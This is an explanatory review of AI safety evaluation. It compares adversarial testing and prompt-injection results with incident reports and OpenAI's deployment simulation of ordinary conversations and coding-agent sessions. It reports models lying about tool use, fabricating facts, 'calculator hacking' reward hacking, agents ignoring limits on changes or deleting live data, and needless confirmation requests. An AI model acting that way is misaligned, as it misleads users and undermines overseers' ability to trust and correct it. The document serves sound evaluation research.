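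Providers can follow a code of practice to show that they comply with Article 55. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists adversarial testing, simulations and surveillance after release among the code's methods for analysing risk. Article 55 sets no maximum attack success rate and doesn't require providers to estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use. A developer could meet all these duties without testing whether an airline's chatbot states the wrong refund rule, because that error would hardly count as a systemic risk.

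## Whether adversarial prompts miss most harmful failures

The argument that adversarial prompts miss many harmful failures has three premises:

1. Many harmful failures happen in ordinary use, when nobody is trying to cause them.
2. Results on adversarial prompts don't tell a developer how often those failures happen.
3. Making a model resist adversarial prompts doesn't by itself prevent them.

If all three are true, a developer who tests mainly with adversarial prompts will test too little for failures in ordinary use. But it doesn't follow that the tests miss most harmful failures. Suppose 85 per cent of harmful failures happen in ordinary use, and adversarial tests find all the others. The tests then miss more than half of all harmful failures only if they miss more than about 59 per cent of those in ordinary use (0.5 ÷ 0.85). A tester trying to provoke one kind of misbehaviour can also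 come across an ordinary mistake, and nobody knows how often that happens.

An attack success rate doesn't account for how often ordinary users send the tested requests, so it can't give a failure rate for ordinary use. Developers can test whether it is a useful guide by using it to forecast failure rates before a release, then checking the forecasts against real conversations afterwards.

### Incidents with and without an attacker

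Reports of real incidents are the most direct evidence on whether harmful failures need an attacker. In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 700 such reports for Giskard, a company that tests AI systems. The reports came from social media, news sites and the public AI Incident Database. They kept only cases that involved a text conversation with a language model, could harm the organisation running the chatbot, and had all or much of the exact conversation on public record.

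The researchers attributed 76 per cent of the incidents in the remaining 68 conversations to flaws in the model, 9 per cent to technical faults and 15 per cent to intentional abuse, so only about ten involved a hostile user. False or invented information was the most common problem, appearing in more than a third of cases. Their examples of legal liability include the Air Canada refund advice.

Le Jeune and colleagues then checked whether existing filters would have caught these failures. They rewrote the chatbot's replies in each conversation to remove the problem and ran the original and corrected versions through ten moderation systems and three general-purpose models. The table shows some of the results.

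| System | Original conversations flagged (of 68) | Corrected versions flagged (of 68) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 8 | 0 |
| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | 29 | 12 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 |
| GPT-4o with a list of hazards | 61 | 5 |

The paper also gives "false positive rates", but these are the share of each system's warnings that were wrong, so the counts are a better guide. LLM Guard caught most of the failures but also flagged more than half of the corrected conversations. Some filters scored low even though the researchers graded them leniently. If a filter couldn't process a whole conversation, the researchers gave it credit for flagging any single message, including one from the user.

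Many filters look for content such as hate speech or threats. A wrong refund rule contains no such content, and a filter can't detect it without access to the airline's real policy. GPT-4o did much better, but it had two advantages: the researchers had drawn up its list of hazards from the same incidents, and it had written the first drafts of the corrected replies.

The most relevant evidence on agents is *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026), which used language models to collect 253 reports published between January 2025 and October 2026, check them against better sources and label their causes. Of the 199 incidents that met the study's criteria, 72 had caused harm. Of those 72, 62 involved no attacker and two were prompt injections. The most common harm was lost data, often because an agent had acted on the wrong database, folder or account. A second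 model labelled the 72 incidents independently and agreed in 66 cases about whether there was an attacker.

Of 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on commercial products, 76 were prompt injections. This is partly inevitable, since someone who demonstrates an attack has to act as the attacker. But a developer who knew about agents' failures only from security research would learn little about the kind that has caused most of the reported damage.

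Wang and colleagues also left out incidents caused by an agent's own malicious owner, such as a criminal telling a coding agent to break into a company. That rule would presumably exclude the espionage campaign in which a state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding tool.

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, classified 499 incidents involving systems that produce text, images, audio or video. Malicious use was the most common cause, with 198 cases, while 56 involved hallucination, meaning false statements presented as facts. Much of the malicious use consisted of deepfakes, such as impersonations of executives and fake pornography. Hallucination was a common cause of incidents involving text, while malicious use was the leading cause for images, audio and video. So the claim that harm mostly happens without a hostile person is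 more plausible for chatbots than for generative AI as a whole.

Even malicious users rarely needed a clever prompt. Only 19 of Li and colleagues' 499 incidents involved a lack of resistance to adversarial prompting. An earlier study, *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), examined 191 reports of misuse from January 2023 to March 2024. In nearly nine out of ten, people used the system's existing capabilities rather than attacking it. The rest were attacks on AI systems, almost all of them demonstrations by researchers. The two exceptions were a tool that lets artists corrupt the training data of models that copy their work and a chatbot with its restrictions removed, and neither relied on an adversarial prompt. The study excluded accidents, so it can't show whether misuse is more common than failure in ordinary use.

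Testing with harmful requests can still find some of this misuse, because testers send plain requests for things like scam emails. But it doesn't reveal a failure when the product is meant to do the harmful thing. In 2023, students in the Spanish town of Almendralejo turned ordinary photographs of their classmates into fake nude images, using a commercial app built for that purpose.

The argument that adversarial prompts miss most harmful failures comes from *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which classified 1,331 reported incidents involving children. Harm occurred most often alongside misuse, poor oversight or an unsuitable setting, and less often alongside a defect in the model. At a school near Baltimore, for example, an AI weapons detector mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. This ordinary mistake became serious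 because nobody had to confirm the alarm before an armed response. The people who classified the incidents agreed only moderately about causes, so the researchers treat those results as provisional.

### Unreported incidents and severe ones

All these counts depend on what becomes public. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared 1,901 incidents with the securities filings of the companies involved and found that fewer than 2 per cent of the incidents appeared in the filings. The incident databases rely on media coverage, which favours large companies and English-speaking countries. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that under-reporting is so widespread that a database probably gives a lower bound for most kinds of harm, even if it overcounts some incidents.

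Counts of public incidents give a lower bound on the total, but they don't show how common attacks are relative to accidents. In both Le Jeune and colleagues' 68 chatbot incidents and Wang and colleagues' 72 agent incidents, cases without an attacker outnumber cases with one by about six to one. If an attack were less than a sixth as likely as an accident to become public, attacks would be the majority of all incidents, public or not.

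Attacks may be under-reported, because companies have reasons to hide a break-in and the victim of a prompt injection may never find out about it. But ordinary mistakes can also stay hidden. The Air Canada case became public because Moffatt took the airline to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars, which most customers wouldn't do, and someone who never learns the correct rule wouldn't know to complain. Li and colleagues add that sensational cases such as deepfakes may be over-reported. Nobody knows whether attacks or accidents are more likely to go unreported.

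Counting incidents also gives an embarrassing reply the same weight as a ruined business. With six accidents for every attack, attacks would still cause most of the harm if the average attack did more than six times as much damage as the average accident. Le Jeune and colleagues give some reason to take this possibility seriously. In about a tenth of their incidents, a user deliberately subverted the chatbot, and these incidents more often had a medium or high impact than those in which the chatbot merely lost track of the conversation.

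Individual cases can be extremely expensive with or without an attacker. Marchal and colleagues mention scammers who obtained 25 million dollars by faking an employee's co-workers on a video call. No attacker was involved when Google's Bard made a factual error in a promotional video, which contributed to a fall of about 100 billion dollars in the market value of Google's parent company. Although investors bore that loss rather than users, it shows how a single disaster could reverse the comparison when each collection has only a few dozen incidents.

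The incident reports are therefore good evidence that many harmful failures happen without an attacker. They also suggest that most reported harm from chatbots and agents happens this way, excluding cases where people misuse their own systems. They can't show that the same is true when unreported harm is included.

### Whether attacks and ordinary failures share a cause

If attacks and ordinary mistakes came from the same weakness, making a model harder to attack would also make it more reliable. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives a mathematical reason to expect this in image classifiers. It compares the tiny, deliberately chosen changes that make a classifier mislabel a photo with the effects of random noise.

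A photo made of *n* numbers can be thought of as a point in a space with *n* dimensions. Suppose a classifier labels the photo correctly, and the boundary beyond which it gets the label wrong is flat and lies at a distance *d*. Now add random noise to each number, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. That part also has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, however large *n* is, and the classifier makes a mistake when it exceeds *d*. If Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*, the error rate under noise is

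μ = Φ(−*d* ÷ σ)

Solving for the distance gives

*d* = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

Suppose the classifier gets 1 per cent of the noisy versions wrong and σ is 0.1. The inverse normal of 0.01 is about −2.33, so the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23. The noise is much longer, with a typical length of σ√*n*. A colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels has three numbers per pixel, so *n* is 150,528 and the typical length is 0.1 × √150,528, or about 38.8. Somebody who knows the right direction can therefore cause an error with a change about 170 times smaller than the random noise, which causes an error only once in 100 attempts.

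On this account, attacks and mistakes under noise both cross the same boundary, so moving it further away helps with both. If training doubled the distance to 0.47, the error rate under the same noise would fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000.

The boundaries of real neural networks are curved, but most of the photos Ford and colleagues tested roughly fit the formula. Training a classifier on attacks also reduced its errors on noisy images, and training it on noise made it somewhat harder to attack. But training on attacks made the classifier worse at recognising images with simulated fog or altered contrast. With the most severe change in contrast, it was 55 per cent accurate, compared with 85 per cent for a classifier trained in the usual way.

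Random noise is also a poor substitute for the variety of real photographs. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared 204 classifiers on artificial changes, such as noise and deliberate attacks, and on natural ones, such as new photos collected in the same way as the original test set. Because better classifiers tend to do better on all of these tests, the researchers measured how far each one exceeded the accuracy expected from its score on the original test.

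This extra robustness transferred poorly. Its correlation with robustness on the fresh photos was 0.24 for noise, blur and similar changes, and −0.05, practically zero, for attacks. Classifiers trained on attacks coped better than expected with small changes between neighbouring video frames, but on average they were less accurate on the hardest frames than comparable classifiers without that training.

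The two results are compatible because Ford and colleagues looked mainly at slightly altered versions of a single photo, while the new photos in Taori and colleagues' main comparison show different objects and scenes. Language models may behave similarly, though this is only an analogy because the experiments used old image classifiers. Training a support bot against attacks might make it more reliable when a customer slightly rewords a question, without helping a customer whose situation the developer never considered.

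### Evidence from current agents

Wang and colleagues provide a more direct test with language models. They rebuilt 96 of the reported incidents as 108 offline simulations, and nearly all of these have a control version designed to differ only in the hazard blamed for the harm. In their version of the Replit deletion, an agent has to fix a bug in an app during a period when changes are forbidden. The app's tests share a database with the live site, so if the agent runs them to check its fix, it deletes the site's records of executives. In the control version, the tests use a temporary database.

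Five current models caused harm in 18 to 33 per cent of sessions with the hazard and at most 1 per cent of sessions without it. The table separates attacks from ordinary hazards. Untrusted instructions are mostly prompt injections.

| Model | Harm with untrusted instructions | Harm with a malicious tool or package | Harm with no attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 62% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 7% | 49% | 20% |
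| GPT-5.6-sol | 9% | 73% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22% | 62% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 28% | 67% | 29% |

Sonnet 4.6 resisted untrusted instructions in all 138 sessions but caused harm in about a quarter of the sessions with no attacker. A developer who had tested it only with prompt injections would have thought it very safe. Similarly, Mythos 5 had the best result so far on one prompt injection benchmark but caused the most serious of Anthropic's four incidents.

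The results don't show that ordinary hazards are worse than attacks in general. All five models did badly when the user had installed a malicious tool or package. Across all attack types, three of the five caused more harm with an attacker than without one, though not always by much. The rates also depend on which incidents the researchers recreated, so they don't show how often customers would encounter either problem.

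There are also signs that the same weakness leads to harm with and without an attacker. Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed untrusted instructions most often, and they also had the highest rates of harm without an attacker. To look for causes, the researchers returned 208 harmful sessions to the first harmful step, changed one thing, such as adding a warning, and let the same model choose again. DeepSeek went ahead despite a clear warning in 22 of its 49 sessions, and Gemini did so in 15 of 49. The other three models did so in 5 of 110. Some of these sessions involved an attacker, so the two patterns aren't entirely separate, but a model that tends to go ahead despite information about a danger may be vulnerable with or without an attacker.

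The researchers found at least one cause in 118 of the 208 sessions. In 94 of those, the task had asked for the harmful step or the agent had never seen the hazard. Learning to distrust strangers' instructions doesn't help an agent whose own user has asked for something dangerous. The agent needs to know what the action will do. In a separate experiment, following each tool output with a note naming the hazard and its consequence reduced harm to 1 in 40 sessions for Sonnet 4.6. With a neutral note of the same length, the five models caused harm in 83 to 98 per cent of sessions.

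Some protections work whether or not there is an attacker. In simulations where a simulated user had to confirm actions, none of the five models caused harm. But with this defence, GPT-5.6-luna finished only 26% of tasks (7 of 27), compared with 40% (94 of 234) without any defence. The study also didn't test whether an attacker could get round the confirmation step.

Good evidence supports the claim that teaching a model to resist adversarial prompts doesn't prevent ordinary failures. The claim is weaker for restrictions on what an agent can do. If a red team persuades a company to remove an agent's access to the live database, the agent also can't wipe the database by accident.

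### When ordinary users resemble attackers

It can be hard to classify a failure as the result of an attack or of ordinary use, because a user can move from one to the other in a single conversation. In January 2024 a customer of the delivery company DPD tried to trace a missing parcel through its chatbot. When it couldn't help, he turned to a mild form of attack, getting it to swear and to write a poem about how bad the company was. Le Jeune and colleagues list this among the incidents with severe consequences for the company.

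Agents can also follow the wrong person's instructions when nobody means any harm. In 21 of the 208 harmful sessions, Wang and colleagues at least halved the rate of harm by removing text written by a third party who was not an attacker. For example, an AI office assistant might read a shared document in which one colleague has asked another to delete last year's invoices. If the assistant deletes them, it makes the same mistake as an agent that obeys a prompt injection. A test with hidden malicious instructions could well reveal this flaw, even though the colleague's request was innocent.

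Testers can also use an attacker's methods to look for ordinary failures. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) describes AutoElicit, a program for testing agents that operate a computer. It starts with a harmless instruction and repeatedly rewords it based on what the agent does, until the agent causes harm. The instruction must stay realistic and free of bad intent. AutoElicit found failures in leading agents. A program searched for these instructions to make an agent misbehave, so they are adversarial prompts in that sense, but an ordinary customer could have written them. The argument against adversarial prompts therefore applies much more strongly to a fixed list of malicious requests than to searching for failures in general. However, AutoElicit's results don't show how often customers write such instructions.

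The hardest cases involve people in distress. Jiao and colleagues discuss a fourteen-year-old who formed a close relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI over several months and died by suicide in 2024. They classify the main failure as excessive reliance on the chatbot or a misleadingly human design, and point out that such a conversation can end in harm even if no single message crosses a safety threshold. Testing one reply at a time could therefore miss the failure.

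A person in crisis may ask for something dangerous, be refused, and ask again, perhaps rewording the request, explaining why they need the answer or saying that it's for a story. Someone trying to break the model's safeguards does the same things, and the text alone may not show which of the two is writing. A model that has learned to treat persistence as an attack might give the same short refusal every time. An attack success rate would count each refusal as a success for the model, but the person in crisis would still have no help. Jiao and colleagues want developers to evaluate whole conversations and to require a chatbot to pass a crisis on to people who can help.

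## Estimating failure rates from real conversations

A developer with records of past conversations can forecast how often a new model will misbehave, then check the forecast against the model's behavior after release. OpenAI has done this both with difficult prompts and with a random sample of ordinary conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) compare the two methods in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They call replaying ordinary conversations to a new model "deployment simulation".

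### Replaying old conversations to a new model

Suppose OpenAI is about to replace model Y with model X. Deployment simulation has five steps:

1. The researchers draw a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with Y. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and delete the rest.
2. They give each of these openings to X, which writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
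4. The researchers add any important new kinds to their list, freeze the instructions for the model that grades each kind, and count how often each one occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. If the company releases X, the researchers apply the same graders to real conversations with X and compare the results with the forecast.

An opening might contain three questions about a tax return, along with Y's answers to the first two. X answers the third. The earlier answers stay as Y wrote them, and the user never responds to X, so the method can't show how a mistake by X would affect the rest of the conversation. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns didn't meaningfully improve the estimates.

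This is operational testing, and it partly meets the objection that a general-purpose model has no known operational profile. In the formula *p* = Σ *Q*(*x*) × *f*(*x*), the sampled openings replace *Q*(*x*) and the graded replies replace *f*(*x*). The developer can sample from the records without specifying how likely each request is. The forecast depends on X's users behaving much like Y's.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 used GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each used GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and software removed identifying details first. The sample excludes business accounts, coding agents, outside programs that call the models directly, and conversations with attached files.

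The researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, using GPT-5 as the grader. Eleven concern content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the others are forms of deception, such as claiming to have finished a task or inventing the results of a search.

None of the 20 categories covers an honest mistake. A response counts as "fabricated facts" only if the model's written reasoning indicates that the information is untrue. If a chatbot gave the wrong refund rule and its reasoning showed no doubt, the error would probably not count toward any of the rates. Deployment simulation could also measure such mistakes, but the developer would need an oracle that contained the right rule.

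The rates look small because they are per reply. GPT-5.4 lied about its tools in about 207 of every 100,000 replies. If replies were independent, a 20-reply conversation would have about a 4 per cent chance of containing such a lie.

### Predicting whether a problem will grow

The main comparison is with Challenging Prompts, a set of real conversations that led earlier models to misbehave. OpenAI uses this set in its system cards and in deciding whether to launch a model, according to its paper *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

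A developer often wants to know only whether a problem will get better or worse. In 13 cases across three model launches, both methods gave a forecast and the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92 per cent) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54 per cent). When smaller changes are included, deployment simulation was correct in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

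Three of the six large changes that Challenging Prompts missed were in extremism. None of the models had produced extremist content in response to that category's prompts, so the test predicted no change at each launch, but in real use the rate rose, fell and rose again. Without extremism, deployment simulation correctly predicts 9 of the other 10 large changes, and Challenging Prompts predicts 7. Much of the gap therefore comes from extremism prompts that had become too easy, and a developer could partly fix this by finding harder ones.

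Another weakness comes from how OpenAI chose the prompts. Suppose an old model fails on 10 of 1,000 requests, and its replacement fails on 10 different ones. The replacement would get a perfect score on a test made from the old model's failures, even though it fails just as often.

The scores are also misleading about which problems are common. GPT-5.4 produced disallowed violent content in 16.9 per cent of the challenging conversations about violence, and disallowed sexual content in 6.7 per cent of those about sex. But in real use, disallowed sexual content was about eight times as common as violent content. OpenAI warns in its system cards that these error rates don't represent average use.

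### Predicting how large it will be

Forecasting a rate is harder than forecasting whether it will rise or fall. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies, with the forecast from deployment simulation in the middle column.

| Misbehaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
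| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

The median error across 60 forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 was a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 in 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but even a crude forecast that got the rough order right would correlate well, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others.

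To compare methods, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how improbable it made the real result. If *p* is the forecast rate and *a* the real one, the penalty is

−[*a* × ln *p* + (1 − *a*) × ln(1 − *p*)]

The penalty is smallest when *p* equals *a*. Being off by a given factor increases the penalty more in a common category than in a rare one.

Deployment simulation had a lower penalty than Challenging Prompts in six of the nine categories that both covered. To see whether luck could explain its better average, the researchers calculated the difference in each category and tried every way of reversing the signs. There are 2⁹ = 512 ways, and 24 of them gave an average at least as favourable to deployment simulation, so *p* = 24 ÷ 512, or 0.0469. (This *p* is the usual measure of statistical significance, not a forecast rate.)

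That is modest evidence, and the comparison put Challenging Prompts at a disadvantage. Challenging Prompts doesn't produce rates, so the researchers had to convert its scores. For each category, they fitted a line to the logarithms of the scores and real rates of earlier models. They had only three earlier models, which is very little data for choosing a slope and an intercept. For non-violent wrongdoing, the line predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 11.4. Another conversion method might have been more accurate.

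Deployment simulation did not predict GPT-5.4's rates of misbehavior better than the assumption that they would match GPT-5.2's. It had a lower penalty in 11 of 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher (*p* = 0.6567). Its best result was the forecast that lies about tools would triple. The error in its forecast that fabricated facts would halve almost exactly offset that gain, and its error on calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining difference in average penalty.

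Williams and colleagues report that deployment simulation was closer than the assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This split favors deployment simulation, because the assumption of no change is by definition wrong by at least that factor in the first group, and nobody knows before a release which categories will be in that group. Still, a developer can never get a warning from a forecast of no change, and the simulation's forecast for lies about tools would have been a useful one.

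The researchers registered a set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. They then improved the simulation and registered the forecasts they published on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. With the March forecasts, the comparison with Challenging Prompts gave *p* = 0.13.

After seeing the results, the team found two mistakes that had favoured its own method. It had miscalculated the estimates from Challenging Prompts, and it had copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. Correcting them weakened the result against Challenging Prompts, raising the *p*-value from 0.006 to 0.0469. The team discloses this and doesn't regard the corrected result as confirmatory.

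### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for a behavior that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web. For example, a user comparing two phone contracts might get a correct total but believe that the model had looked up current prices, when it had only added the numbers in the question.

OpenAI classes this habit as reward hacking. It was the only significant new form of misalignment that Williams and colleagues knew of in ChatGPT conversations during the period. Their audit found it in a simulated release of GPT-5.1, so OpenAI could have discovered it before the real release. The original conversations didn't have to contain the habit, because GPT-5.1 produced it in its own replies. This is encouraging, but it is a single success with a fairly common problem that the researchers already knew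 about.

For GPT-5.4, deployment simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate was 11.0, so the forecast implied a drop of about 85%, when the rate actually more than tripled.

To find out why forecasts went wrong, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the openings of its own real conversations and measured its simulated behaviour again. Call the result the rerun rate. Then

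forecast ÷ real rate = (forecast ÷ rerun rate) × (rerun rate ÷ real rate)

The ratio of forecast to rerun rate shows the effect of using the old model's conversations, since nothing else differs. The ratio of rerun rate to real rate shows how much the simulation differs from the live product. Suppose the forecast is 10, the rerun rate 20 and the real rate 80. The old conversations make the forecast too low by a factor of 2, and the simulation makes it too low by a further factor of 4, for a combined factor of 8. If the real rate were 10 instead, the two errors would cancel and the forecast would match the real rate exactly.

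The largest errors, including the one on calculator hacking, came mainly from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the live service. They have since corrected this, which is easier than correcting for changes in what people ask.

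OpenAI also used deployment simulation before it released GPT-5.5. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) describes the method as "still experimental" and reports that its estimates are sometimes significantly biased. OpenAI measured these biases by replaying GPT-5.4's conversations to GPT-5.4 itself and comparing the replies with the real ones. A developer can run this check before releasing the next model to get some warning about which forecasts to distrust.

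Changes in what people ask mattered less, but the models in the study were closely related and used in similar ways. A new tool or a large improvement in ability could attract different requests. Even for a single model, the rate in a typical category varied more from week to week than it did between successive models. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of this variation. The variation suggests that developers should sample the most recent conversations, and that a single rate for each model hides substantial changes over time.

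### What the comparison leaves out

The results are weaker evidence against adversarial prompts than they may seem. The tests that scored 54 per cent were one set of conversations from ordinary traffic, chosen because they had caused trouble, though The Decoder's report, *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, calls them "standard tests". Some of the users may have been trying to break the rules, but no red team wrote the prompts and no program searched for them. Prompts written by attackers are even less like ordinary requests, so they might be a worse guide to ordinary use, but the study didn't test this.

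Challenging Prompts also covers only disallowed content, not deception, so the study can't show whether difficult prompts about fabricated facts or unfinished work would predict those problems.

OpenAI tested its own method on its own models with its own graders. Using the same grader before and after release makes the comparison fair but can hide the grader's errors. If the grader misses half of all harassment, the forecast can match the measured rate even though both are half the true rate.

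Both methods have had problems with their oracles. GPT-5.5 seemed to have become worse at avoiding hateful content on Challenging Prompts, where its score fell from 0.943 to 0.868. OpenAI investigated and found that the low score came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. In the deployment simulation for the same model, fabricated facts appeared to increase. OpenAI thinks that removing personal details from the conversations may have led the grader to flag fabrications that weren't there.

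OpenAI still uses Challenging Prompts and red-teaming, and presents deployment simulation as an addition to them. The method can't be expected to measure failures that occur less than about once in 200,000 messages. For more common problems, its advantage over an attack success rate is that it produces a prediction that later events can prove wrong.

### Simulating an agent's tools

An agent's work is much harder to replay than a chat. A coding agent may call tools hundreds of times during a task, and the results depend on files and online services that have since changed. If the developer lets an unreleased model use the real tools, the model could delete data or leak secrets during the test.

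Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model play the part of the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions in which OpenAI's own employees had used its agent, Codex. The simulator had four aids:

- the record of the original session, so that a repeated command could get the original result;
- a copy of the code as it had been at the time, on which it could run commands that needed nothing from outside;
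- a database of tool calls and responses from other sessions;
- read-only access to online services.

The record is useful because it preserves temporary faults, such as a lost connection, and unexpected failures like these often set off misbehaviour.

The researchers tested the simulation's realism by showing GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asking which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6 per cent of the time when the simulation used none of the aids and 49.5 per cent of the time when it used all four, about the rate expected from guessing.

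A simulated result can be believable but wrong. If an agent deletes a folder, the simulator may report success where the real system would have refused permission, and a judge who sees only the text cannot tell. The record of the original session also helps less when a new model works very differently, although developers need to test exactly those differences. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, its rates of misbehaviour were close to the real rates. This gives some further reassurance, but forecasting a new model's rates is a harder test.

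OpenAI has used this method on later models. It estimated that GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more than GPT-5.4 as a coding agent, although nearly all the cases were minor. GPT-5.5 was clearly more likely to treat existing work as its own, ignore limits on which changes it could make, or start acting when the user had only asked a question. Users with no hostile intent can encounter any of these problems.

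OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many warnings for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures describe use by OpenAI's staff, who may give an agent different work and permissions than it gets elsewhere. OpenAI made the same point about its GPT-5.5 results, treating them mainly as evidence about internal use.

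### Using public conversations

Outside researchers don't have access to OpenAI's records. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried to replace them with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had agreed to share their conversations in return for free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Sheahan and Carroll had five newer OpenAI models write a final reply to about 100,000 of these conversations. On average, the estimated rates were within a factor of about three of the real ones, and 95 per cent were within a factor of about 11. The estimates are too imprecise to distinguish 10 cases in 100,000 from 20, but they are usually good enough to tell a common problem from a rare one. The WildChat conversations also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to the real one, even though they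 took place years before the behaviour appeared.

For the three models that Williams and colleagues tested with both sources, estimates were off by an average factor of 1.75 with OpenAI's recent private data and 2.44 with WildChat. Estimates from WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9 per cent of comparisons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning, which matters when a grader must judge whether the model knew something was false. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for deception-related categories and similar misbehaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

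WildChat worked least well for problems that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as lying about tools or promising to work in the background. They report that estimation errors in these six categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. This is hard to reconcile with the average factor of 3.6, which covers eight categories, including these six. The researchers may have averaged the errors differently, or a few extreme cases may account for most of the higher figure. Either way, WildChat is poor material for testing agents, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3 per cent consisted of a greeting.

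### When invented tests give the same ranking

Sheahan and Carroll also compared developers by giving 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and using GPT-5.4 to flag any reply it classified as misaligned. They compared the results with published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models. Petri generates multi-turn conversations designed to elicit serious misbehaviour, such as deception or resistance to human oversight.

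Eleven models had scores from both sources, and the two rankings were almost identical. Their rank correlation was 0.973, where 1 means exactly the same order. Of the 55 pairs of models, 53 were in the same order in both rankings.

This is surprising because WildChat is mostly short, everyday exchanges, while Petri was designed to look for bad behaviour. One explanation is that a model that behaves well in ordinary conversations also tends to behave well when the stakes are high. In that case, ordinary conversations can give some evidence about dangerous behaviour that rarely occurs in them.

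Sheahan and Carroll more cautiously suggest that Petri's overall score may largely reflect common faults, such as inventing facts, agreeing too readily or misjudging when to refuse. A model with many such faults would do badly on both tests. The agreement between the tests would then show little about serious misbehaviour, but it would show that invented tests can track ordinary failures quite well. That counts against any general claim that tests designed to provoke misbehaviour are uninformative about normal use.

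The data don't show which explanation is right, and there are others. Scores from both sources follow a similar trend over time, and any two tests on which newer models do better would agree to some extent. OpenAI's judge may also favour OpenAI's models. Using the company's older o3 model as the judge produced nearly the same order, but o3 could share the bias. Some points on the published Petri chart had no labels, so the researchers inferred the models' names from their release dates.

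A ranking also does not show how often models fail, since two models can keep the same order whether they fail once in 100 conversations or once in 10,000. Petri's scores may therefore help a buyer choose between models but not estimate how often either one will fail. The result also does not automatically extend to a fixed list of jailbreaks, which is much narrower than an audit that generates varied situations and adapts over several turns.

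### Failures that users reveal

Some mistakes become visible only when the user responds. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a user who asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete selected data under certain conditions. The request was unclear about whether to remove only the cells in particular columns or the whole row. ChatGPT wrote a macro that deleted entire rows, without asking which the user meant or suggesting a backup. The user ran it and reported, with surprise and annoyance, that all their data was gone.

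A grader who saw only ChatGPT's reply might well have approved it, since the code worked and matched one reasonable reading of the request. The user's next message shows that this reading was wrong, but deployment simulation stops before that message.

OpenAI uses language models to search past conversations for signs that the user's mood has worsened, then to judge whether something ChatGPT did was responsible. It uses other models to group the cases and reveal patterns. Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a breach of the Model Spec, the company's published guidelines.

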